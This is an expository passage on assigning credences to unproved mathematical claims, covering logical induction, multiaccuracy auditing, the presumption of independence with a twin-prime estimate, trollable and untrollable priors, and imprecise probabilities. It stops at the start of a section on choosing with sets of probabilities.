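A prover publishes more theorems every day. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent can see these theorems and tries to assign good credences to claims that the prover will take much longer to settle.

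The opponents are traders, programs that place orders each day based on the prices so far. A trader must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ steps. This limit grows every day, but a calculation that takes 2ⁿ steps soon exceeds it.

Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so the definition values them under every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each assignment gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it can gain without limit while risking a bounded amount. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

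A trader can profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose the prover shows that A or B is true, but the axioms can neither prove nor disprove either one. A trader that earlier bought ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents has spent $5, and its shares are now worth at least $10 in every remaining truth assignment. The criterion therefore penalizes incoherent credences even in claims that can't be proved or disproved.

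Polynomial time is a convenient limit, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that it is not crucial to the definition. If traders had to finish within about n² steps, the agent would need less computation to withstand them, but it would also learn less.

### Selling sevens at 50 cents

Suppose an agent gives a credence of 1/2 to every unsettled claim. A trader picks a series of remote digits of pi and sells the agent shares in "this digit is 7". It receives 50 cents for each share and has to pay out $1 for one share in ten, so its average gain per share is:

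0.50 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.40

The trader also has to limit its risk. If it sold a share every day while the prover took years over each digit, its possible losses on unsettled shares would grow without limit. It therefore sells one share and waits for the prover to settle that digit before selling the next, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk on an unsettled share. A run of sevens would lose it money, but if one in ten of the digits it bets on is a 7 in the long run, its worst loss is finite and its gains have no limit. Its expected profit after 1,000 settled shares is about $400.

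A more cautious trader can profit however common sevens are. It sells one share in each of the ten possible values of a digit for a total of $5 and later pays out exactly $1, so it is certain to gain $4 on every digit.

Smaller errors are exploitable too. At a price of 0.12, selling sevens earns 2 cents a share, which still adds up to an unlimited gain. The agent is safe only if its credence converges to 0.1.

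### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* has four parts, the first of which lists the traders. No general procedure can determine whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n it runs each program for the number of steps its paired polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid order by then, that trader makes no trade. This guarantees that the list contains every polynomial-time trader and no slower ones.

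The second part makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and shrinks the copy's orders so that it cannot lose more than b under any assignment that is still possible. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 is down $6 under one assignment, and its next order could lose another $8 there. Only $4 of its budget is left, so the algorithm halves the order. A trader that exploits the market has a limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough budget never has its orders shrunk and exploits the market just as well.

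Next, the algorithm combines the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm". Trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and it starts trading on day k. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any single copy could gain without limit, the firm could too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains.

The last part of the algorithm finds prices at which the firm cannot profit. Suitable prices can be defined by a rule that raises the price of each share the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each share it wants to sell, always staying between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no adjustment. At those prices the firm places no orders, except perhaps to buy shares for $1 or sell them for nothing, and neither can make money. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough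 to these prices that the firm can gain at most $2^(−n) on day n. The firm's total gain is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Since the firm cannot gain without limit, neither can any trader on the list.

A small example shows how such a market learns. Suppose that only two traders deal in "this digit is 7", and that the price is p:

- The first orders 3 × (0.1 − p) shares.
- The second orders 0.5 − p shares.

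A negative order is a sale. The orders cancel at a price of 0.2, where the first trader sells 0.3 of a share and the second buys it. If one digit in ten is a 7, the second trader loses an average of 3 cents per digit to the first. Its budget runs down, so its orders have to shrink. When they have halved, the price is about 0.16. As they approach zero, the price approaches 0.1 and the second trader's estimate of 1/2 loses its influence on the price.

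Brouwer's theorem applies only if a small change in price makes a small change in each order, so the definition of a trader requires this. A sentence that refers to its own price, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents", shows why. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. Traders that switch gradually from buying to selling must do nothing at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the agent's credences converge to 0.5.

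### Learning before the proofs arrive

A logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges. If the credence kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. The final credences are also coherent with everything the axioms can prove. Like the better priors over theories, they give positive credence to every sentence the axioms do not refute.

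The more useful results concern the agent's credences before proofs are available. For any list of theorems, one for each day, that a polynomial-time program can generate, the agent's credence in the nth theorem on day n converges to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. For any one input, the prover can confirm the claim by running the program to the end, which may take far longer than n days for input n. If the agent stayed doubtful, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 99 cents, wait for the proof and make at least a cent in profit. A logical inductor therefore learns to be nearly certain that the output will be 0, 1 or 2 long before anyone has run the program on that input. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust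 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

A logical inductor also learns from earlier cases how claims are connected. Its credences in "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to 1, even if it has no idea which is true. If exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, its credences in each group come to add up to 3. An agent that instead repaired its credences one group at a time would have to work out the connection first.

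*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying logical induction in game theory to programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within a set time that its opponent will cooperate too. It can only find a proof or fail to find one. A program using logical induction could assign a credence to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while searching for a proof.

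### Calibration and bias

A logical inductor is calibrated wherever calibration is well defined. Suppose it gives a credence of about 0.8 to infinitely many claims in a series. If the share of these claims that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent.

The condition is necessary because the share may never settle. *Logical Induction* gives the example of claims that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own remote digit of pi, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Each new cluster makes up about 90 per cent of all the cases so far, so the share of true claims keeps swinging, to at least 0.9 after a true cluster and at most 0.1 after a false one. An agent that cannot predict the digits should still give each claim 1/2, even though its record will look terrible most of the time. A logical inductor converges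 to 1/2 here if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem.

Calibration is also easy to fake. An agent that is right about only 70 per cent of the claims it rates at 0.8 can improve its record by giving 0.8 to some claims that it knows are true. The theorems about bias rule this out. Let cᵢ be the agent's credence in claim i on day i, and let tᵢ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let wᵢ be a weight from 0 to 1 that picks out a class of claims. The agent's average bias on that class is:

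Σ wᵢ(cᵢ − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The weights may depend on the agent's own prices, but a polynomial-time program must be able to compute them, and they must sum to infinity. If the average bias converges, it converges to 0. It is certain to converge if the agent gets good feedback, meaning that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each claim in the class is true before the agent has to judge the next one.

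Given good feedback, a logical inductor ends up unbiased on every class that a fast program can pick out, simultaneously. This avoids the problem of choosing a class in ordinary recalibration. However, the inductor needs infinitely many cases in each class.

A logical inductor also corrects its credences early. As n grows, its credence in the nth claim on day n approaches the credence it expects to have later. An agent that expects to lower its credence tomorrow should lower it today. Otherwise, a trader could profit by selling shares in the claim now and buying them back later at a lower price.

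### Uniform credences as something learned

The digits of pi are fixed, but they look random to anyone who cannot compute them. *Logical Induction* defines this apparent randomness relative to the traders. A sequence of claims is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them is true in the long run, and the fraction is the same in every subsequence that a polynomial-time program could pick out using the market's prices. The agent's credence in the nth claim on day n then converges to p. If it stayed too high, a trader could profit by selling shares one at a time, as with the sevens.

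If no fast method predicts the digits, the agent therefore ends up with a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a remote digit. It learned this frequency because every other price was exploitable, without starting from the Principle of Indifference or being told to list ten possibilities instead of two.

A frequency is the right credence only for claims that no fast method can predict. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in polynomial time, so a trader could work it out on day n, and the agent would have to learn the digit itself. The paper's example therefore uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grow so fast that the fourth already has far too many digits to write out. There is also a polynomial-time test for whether an n-digit number is prime, so a logical inductor that considers one such number on each day n will converge to the right answers, not to the base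 rate.

The Benford test, which Garrabrant and others proposed before logical induction, checks whether an agent can learn a frequency that is not uniform. For each number in a fast-growing sequence, the agent has to state its credence that the first digit is a 1. The first number is 3³, or 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each an exponent of the one below.

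Treating the question as yes or no gives a probability of 1/2, and treating the nine possible first digits as equally likely gives 1/9. Benford's law gives a better answer. In many collections of numbers, including the powers of 2, the share with first digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for d = 1. Three of the first ten powers of 2 (16, 128 and 1,024) start with a 1.

The law follows if numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A number starts with a 1 if it lies between a power of 10 and twice that power, so the part of its logarithm after the decimal point is below log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. The probability is therefore uniform over logarithms instead of digits. An agent that had to choose a list of equally likely possibilities in advance could easily choose the wrong one.

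An agent passes the test if its credence converges to log₁₀ 2. The table compares the three answers, assuming that the first digits follow Benford's law.

| Credence that the first digit is 1 | A trader's average gain per share | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.199, by selling | 0.250 |
| 1/9 | 0.190, by buying | 0.246 |
| 0.301 | 0 | 0.210 |

A logical inductor passes if the series is pseudorandom with frequency log₁₀ 2, which seems likely but is an assumption. The result is also purely theoretical, because direct calculation could not settle even the third number within the lifetime of the universe. A person would estimate the frequency from a series that is easy to check, such as the powers of 2. Traders can do this too, but the theorem sets no limit on how long the agent takes to learn from them.

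### No promise for any particular day

These guarantees concern the long run. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's credences on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. It could give every sentence a credence of 0 on day 23 and still meet the criterion. The definition also allows a trader to win a billion dollars, as long as its winnings never exceed some finite limit. If an agent has to make one judgement today, the criterion doesn't guarantee that the judgement will be any good.

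There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below 1, and name a day after which the agent's credence would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. You could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking its credence against higher and higher thresholds. If the sentence was a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. Otherwise its credence would converge to something below 1, so you would eventually find it below a threshold after the named day. This procedure would decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do.

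The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It tries one set of prices after another, and for each it checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the firm trades. With 100 sentences there are about 10^30 assignments. It doesn't choose which questions to work on, so it would not help Savage's bettor concentrate on the digit with money on it. The paper presents it as a theoretical model, comparable to Solomonoff induction, that is not intended for practical use.

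If a general claim about whole numbers is true but unprovable, the agent's credence in it stays below 1 even in the limit, although the agent may confirm every case. A logical inductor therefore fails Gaifman's condition, as must any computable method that is coherent in the limit.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) covers only problems that a computer can decide, because a bet on a sentence that has no proof or refutation has no outcome. Logical induction partly solves this problem, since it can value combinations of shares that never pay out. But it requires little of the credence in a single undecidable sentence beyond settling somewhere between 0 and 1.

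### Judging a method by its average score

MacFie's own approach is to evaluate a whole method for assigning credences. He points out that scoring a method by its worst case gives a trivial answer. If a method's Brier score were below 0.25 on every claim in a class, each credence would be on the right side of 1/2, and rounding it to 0 or 1 would solve every problem. Any method that cannot do this scores at least 0.25 on some claim, so always assigning 1/2 is optimal among such methods. For ordinary mathematical work, MacFie suggests averaging the score over the problems that come up in practice.

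Vanessa Kosoy's theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators develops the average-case approach. Let f be the truth value of a randomly chosen claim, and let P be the credence that a fast method gives it. P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time method Q:

average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε

Here ε is a small allowance that shrinks as the problems get larger. Kosoy proves that such estimators exist for some kinds of problem.

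An optimal estimator P has almost no bias that a fast program could find. Suppose P were too high by d on a class of claims that a fast program could recognize, and that this class made up a share s of all the claims. Subtracting d from the credences in that class would improve the average score by s·d². Since no fast method can improve the score by more than ε, d can be at most √(ε/s). If ε is 0.0001, the bias on any recognizable half of the claims is at most about 0.014.

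For example, giving every number below one million the base rate of 0.08 as its probability of being prime scores about 0.074. Giving even numbers 0 and odd numbers 0.16 improves the score to about 0.067, and checking the last digit takes almost no time. A uniform credence or a base rate is optimal only when no such quick improvement is left.

Kosoy's standard requires a known distribution of how often each kind of problem will come up, while logical induction works without one by learning from whatever series of claims it is given. Both theories describe what happens in the limit, and neither gives the value of ε or the quality of the credences at the sizes a real agent handles.

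### Markets for decisions

Savage's bettor needs to know which option to take, but he doesn't need credences in every sentence of arithmetic. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address this kind of choice in their theory of bounded inductive rationality. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes their agent as one that lets the highest-bidding trader make each decision. The paper interprets both this theory and logical induction as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that nobody can reliably beat the market.

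Each trader recommends an option and promises a reward. The winner pays what it promised and receives what the option actually earns, so traders that promise too much lose their money. The agent must also keep testing each fast trader's recommendations.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take either $2 in cash or a ticket that pays $10 if its guess at a remote digit of pi is right. A trader that promises $10 from the ticket wins the first auctions. If it can only guess, the ticket earns $1 on average, so the trader loses an average of $9 a round and soon cannot afford to bid. A trader that recommends the cash and promises $2 breaks even, so the agent learns to take the cash.

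If a fast program can compute the digits, a trader that uses it earns $10 every time. That trader can outbid the others indefinitely, so the agent learns to take the ticket and follow its guess. The agent values the ticket at $1 or $10 depending on what its traders can compute, and it doesn't need coherent credences in the ten digits to do so. But the agent may lose many rounds before it learns this, and the theory sets no limit on how many.

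## Starting from a default and correcting it

An agent can use a method from machine learning to remove large biases from its credences on a fixed list of classes of claims. It starts by giving every claim a credence of 1/2, then repeatedly looks for a class on which its credences are wrong on average and corrects them. Logical induction sets no limit on how many mistakes an agent makes before its credences become good, but this method has a weaker goal and limits the mistakes made before reaching it.

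Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, adapted the method from earlier computer science research on pseudorandomness to make predictions about people fairer. For example, a lender's model might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan, which can be right on average but unfair to the members who would repay. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, cite a study of three commercial systems that identify gender from photographs. All three were about 90 per cent accurate overall, but they were up to 34 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The method works equally well when the cases are mathematical claims.

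### Correcting one class at a time

The agent needs a list of classes and a sample of claims that it has already settled. It then follows four steps:

1. Give every claim a credence of 1/2.
2. For each class, compare the average credence with the share of claims that are true.
3. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift every credence in the class by the difference, stopping at 0 or 1.
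4. Repeat until every class is within the tolerance.

Suppose each claim is that a particular whole number below one million is prime. About 8 per cent of these claims are true. The list has four classes: all numbers, even numbers, odd numbers and multiples of 3.

| Correction | Even numbers | Odd multiples of 3 | Other odd numbers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
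| All numbers, down 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.074 |
| Even numbers, down 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.070 |
| Odd numbers, up 0.08 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.067 |
| Multiples of 3, down 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| Many further rounds | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.061 |

The agent has to correct the multiples of 3 several times because they overlap with the other classes. Half of them are even and already have a credence of 0, so the class average is 0.08. The first correction therefore removes only half the error in the odd multiples of 3. It also leaves the odd numbers as a whole too low on average, so the agent has to raise them again. The credences in the last row are the best possible for an agent that checks only whether a number is divisible by 2 or 3.

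### Why the corrections run out

The limit on the number of corrections comes from the Brier score. Kim and colleagues use tests that give each claim a weight w from −1 to 1. A test of one class, for example, gives claims in that class a weight of 1 and all others 0. If c is the agent's credence in a claim and t is the claim's truth value, the bias on a test is the average of w(c − t). Credences are multiaccurate if the bias is at most a tolerance a for every test on the list. The list also includes each test with the signs of its weights reversed, to detect credences that are too low.

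Suppose a test finds a bias of b, which is at least a. The agent subtracts bw from each credence, and its average Brier score becomes:

average of (c − t)² − 2b × average of w(c − t) + b² × average of w²

The middle term is −2b². The last term is at most b², because every weight is in the range from −1 to 1. The correction therefore lowers the score by at least b², and so by at least a². If it pushes a credence below 0 or above 1, moving the credence back to that limit brings it closer to the truth.

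The score starts at 1/4 and cannot fall below 0, so the agent makes at most 1/(4a²) corrections, however many tests are on the list. This limit is 25 when a is 0.1 and 2,500 when a is 0.01.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error within each class. As with Kosoy's estimators, correcting an error of d in a share s of the claims lowers the score by sd². If every class contains at least a tenth of the claims and the tolerance is 0.1, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.001, so there can be at most 250 corrections.

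The argument works from any starting point. An agent whose raw judgement has a score of 0.15 can start there and will make at most 15 corrections when a = 0.1. Starting there is better than starting from 1/2 if the judgement contains information that none of the tests could recover. Alternatively, the agent can start from 1/2 and use its raw judgement x as one of the tests, with weight 2x − 1. If the bias on this test is −0.1, the agent moves a claim with a raw credence of 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.58. With this method, the agent relies on its judgement only as far as the settled claims support it.

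Multiaccuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. If half the claims in a class are true and an agent gives a random half of the claims a credence of 1 and the rest 0, its average credence is correct but it is badly overconfident. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, multicalibration, which requires credences to be roughly calibrated within every class. Their procedure splits each class by stated credence and corrects the pieces. Because the pieces are smaller than the classes, the upper bound on the number of corrections is higher, roughly 100 times higher when the tolerance is 0.1.

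### What the auditor needs and what it misses

Kim and colleagues call the program that looks for biased classes an auditor. It needs settled claims drawn at random from the kind the agent will face. For multiaccuracy, the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so going from a thousand classes to a million at most roughly doubles it.

This applies to a list that the agent fixes in advance. An auditor that can invent classes after seeing the results may just be correcting for luck. If ten of 20 settled claims are true, it could put exactly those ten in a class and raise their credences to 1. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using a fresh sample in each round. If data are scarce, the agent can reuse the same sample more safely by adding random noise to the auditor's measurements. Kim and colleagues also point out that removing the bias from every conceivable class would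 require knowing every answer.

The auditor cannot correct a class it cannot pick out. In the example, numbers that end in 5 and are not multiples of 3 keep a credence of 0.24, even though 5 is the only prime among them. The auditor can also miss large errors in very small classes, and it cannot detect when the settled answers are wrong.

Searching a long list is slow. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that achieving multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning. That task is to find a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given family does noticeably better than chance. Computer scientists think no fast method exists for many rich families of rules. When a fast auditor finds no bias, it may therefore have missed bias that is hard to find.

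### The presumption of independence

Auditing requires many settled cases, so it is little help with a single question such as how many twin primes there are below some enormous number. (Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.) Mathematicians often answer such questions by treating the parts of a problem as unrelated until they find a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the default for an agent that has credences in A and B but knows nothing about how they are related:

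P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The principle of indifference supplies a default credence for each claim, while this rule supplies a default for how claims are connected.

A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, which gives a first estimate of the number of twin primes up to N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with a probability of about 1/ln² N, so there are about N/ln² N pairs for very large N. For N equal to one million, adding up 1/ln² x for each x is more accurate, because smaller numbers are more often prime. The total is about 6,247 pairs.

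The two claims are related, however. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. For each larger prime p, the presumption of independence gives a chance of (1 − 1/p)² that p divides neither number. But p can't divide both, so the true chance is 1 − 2/p. The estimate therefore needs to be multiplied by:

(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)²

This is 3/4 for p = 3 and 15/16 for p = 5, and it approaches 1 as p grows.

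| Relation taken into account | Factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 0.966 | 8,248 |

Together, these factors raise the estimate by about 32 per cent. Mathematicians write the combined factor as 2C₂, where C₂ is the twin prime constant, about 0.660. There are 8,169 pairs below one million, and the corrected estimate is 1 per cent too high. But the first correction alone made the estimate worse, moving it from 1,922 too low to 4,325 too high.

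### Chance and overlooked relations

An estimate of this kind can be wrong by chance. The uncorrected method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The method already allows for such variation, so the difference is no reason to doubt it.

It can also be wrong because of a relation nobody has noticed, and the method does not allow for this. The expected number of twin primes grows without limit, so applying the presumption again gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one number in any such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

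An agent should therefore adjust the method's probability before adopting it as a credence. It can use the formula for doubtful arguments, p = cq + (1 − c)b, where q is the method's probability and c is the chance that the agent has missed no important relation.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how an estimate can fall and then rise as it is corrected. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8 per cent chance that a solution exists. Checking a small case lowers this to 2.3 per cent. Any solution can be scaled up to give others, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent. Two further corrections, for how fourth powers are spread out and for their remainders after division by 5, raise it to 1.7 and then 2.2 per cent.

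For n = 3, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, and predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. More careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

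Revisions this large seem rare. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, whereas the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. In 1988, mathematicians proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues sampled a list of 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because there is no formal standard for what counts as a good argument.

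### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for uncertain arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return the best estimate in light of those arguments. They propose six conditions:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
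- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If the arguments include a proof that a quantity is at least 0, so is the estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Neither does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If no argument links two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

They know of no estimator that satisfies all six conditions. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, fails the third. It works through a calculation step by step, keeping track of selected relations between the intermediate results and treating the rest as zero.

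For example, suppose X, Y and Z each average 0, and their squares each average 1. The products XY and YZ both average 0.9, but the estimator has no information about XZ and treats its average as 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0, or −1.2, although a square can't be negative. The default of 0 is poor here because X and Z are both closely related to Y. The maximum-entropy method would set the average of XZ to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For more complicated relations, the researchers know of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computing time.

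A logical inductor does not solve this problem. It would not raise its credence that there are infinitely many twin primes just because someone showed it the argument, although it would eventually learn to give weight to such arguments if they kept yielding good predictions.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any digits, the estimator assigns each one 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so its estimate of the sum is 90. The first digit is 5, so calculating it raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which lowers the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

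Two proposed conditions are meant to express the principle. Iterated estimation requires the estimator's current estimate to equal its prediction of its estimate after more arguments. For example, if its estimate is 90 before the first calculation, it must predict an estimate of 90 afterwards. Error orthogonality requires the estimator to predict no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimates of any others. With such a correlation, it could use the other estimates to reduce the error.

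An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The paper therefore also considers an accuracy condition, which requires the estimator's actual errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors over a known collection of problems. This is essentially multiaccuracy, with the predictors as the tests. But for estimating products of random quantities that follow a joint bell curve, the paper proves that computing an accurate estimator of a simple form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

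### Selected arguments

A valid argument can make a good estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2.

When the arguments are random, this is bad luck, and more arguments will tend to correct it. The error is much more serious if someone chooses which arguments to show. Suppose there are 1,000 such quantities, half of them 1 and half −1, so their sum is 0. Someone who shows the agent only the proofs for the positive ones will push its estimate to 500 without saying anything false. Similarly, someone who mentions only divisibility by 2 can double the estimate of twin primes.

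Auditing has the same weakness. If half the claims in a class are true but someone supplies a sample of only true ones, the auditor will raise every credence in the class to 1. Each correction is guaranteed to improve the score only on the kind of claims that the sample represents.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want an estimator that resists such selection. Once it has a good argument, such as the corrected one for twin primes, further arguments should barely change its estimate, however misleadingly they are selected. They leave this as an open problem.

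### Trollable mathematicians

Abram Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that ordinary Bayesian updating offers no protection from selected proofs. A "troll" is someone who manipulates an agent's credences by choosing which true theorems to show it. In the simplest version, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, a program can compute the agent's credences. They respect "and", "or" and "not", and no theorem has a credence of 0. The agent updates in the usual way on each theorem it sees. Let x be any claim with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The troll can lower the credence in x as follows:

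1. Find a theorem t that has a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that x is true. There must be one. Otherwise, a program could separate all theorems from all refutable sentences by checking which have a conditional credence above 1/2, and no program can separate them.
2. Show the agent "if x, then t". This is also a theorem, because t is true whatever x is.
3. The agent rules out every possibility in which x is true and t is false. This removes at least half the probability of x and none of the probability of not-x, so the odds of x fall by at least half.
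4. Repeat with a new theorem.

If the credence in x starts at 1/2, ten rounds bring it below 0.001. The troll can raise it again by doing the same with not-x.

Suppose, for example, that the agent considers x and t unrelated and gives each a credence of 1/2, so the four combinations of true and false have probability 1/4 each. Learning "if x, then t" rules out the combination where x is true and t is false, which lowers the credence in x to 1/3. If the agent then learns t itself, the credence in x returns to 1/2. The troll lowered it by withholding the theorem t, which is irrelevant to x, and revealing only a weaker statement that follows from t.

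In Demski's main version, the agent updates on the fact that a theorem is provable, and the result is similar for a wide range of claims. For some claims that can be neither proved nor refuted, the troll can keep the agent's credence swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. It can also make the agent very confident of claims that later turn out to be false. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* argues that a troll with less computing power can succeed too, because it does not have to halve the odds with each theorem. If each one lowers the odds by 1 per cent, 69 will halve them.

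Demski had favoured these updates because an agent planning ahead for a possible proof would endorse them. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he calls his version of coherence a highly questionable model of bounded rationality, partly because of the trolling result.

### A prior that limits the damage

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski describes a prior found by Sam Eisenstat that resists trolls. Like Demski's earlier prior, it draws a random sequence of sentences, but it checks them for contradictions using only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat treats this sequence as the order in which the agent learns things. When the agent sees its fifth theorem, it updates both on the theorem being true and on it being the fifth sentence in the sequence.

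Let μ(x) be the chance of drawing x in a single draw. As long as nothing the agent has seen settles x, the next sentence could be x itself, with a chance of at least μ(x). The next sentence could also be not-x, with a chance of at least μ(not-x). The credence in x therefore always stays between these limits:

μ(x) ≤ credence in x ≤ 1 − μ(not-x)

If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.1, the agent's credence in an unsettled x stays between 0.1 and 0.9, whichever theorems it sees. The credences converge, and their final values depend only on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order.

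The protection is weak for most claims. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a version of the post with drawings, points out that the values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many can exceed any given positive size. For example, at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more. For nearly all other claims, the probability can still swing from below 0.01 to above 0.99 within the limits, although the swings must eventually die out. Logical inductors also resist trolls in the long run, because their credences converge.

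An agent using Eisenstat's prior doesn't learn that someone is selecting its evidence. After a long run of theorems that all count against x, it still expects the next sentence to be a random draw. Demski reports a suggestion that the agent should model how the troll chooses proofs, just as someone estimating the colours in a ball pit should ask how the balls they saw were picked. An agent that expects only evidence against x has little reason to change its credence when such evidence arrives. But Demski had not found a good way to build this into a prior.

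He is more concerned that agents may troll themselves by how they choose which proofs to look for. An agent that stops looking once the arguments favour the answer it expected is selecting evidence, as a troll does. It can reduce this risk by choosing what to check before it knows the results, and by choosing at random where possible. With the 1,000 quantities that sum to 0, checking 100 at random and multiplying their sum by 10 typically gives an error of about 95, while the 500 selected proofs gave an error of 500.

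## Ranges of probability instead of a single number

An agent that has no record of its errors, or that suspects someone has selected its evidence, may be unable to trust its judgement or to correct it. If it falls back on a credence of 1/2, it still has a precise opinion. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true must be worth exactly $50 to the agent, just as if it knew that half of all such claims were true. Some philosophers think the agent should have an imprecise credence instead, such as the range from 0.1 to 0.8.

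The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with two coins. You know that the first coin is fair and have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know nothing about the second. If you have to give a single number, symmetry suggests 0.5 for both coins. With ranges, you can give heads a probability of 0.5 for the first coin and a range of 0 to 1 for the second.

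Ranges also answer Norton's complaint that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone with no idea about a digit can give "it is 7", "it is 9" and "it is 7 or 9" the same range, 0 to 1.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

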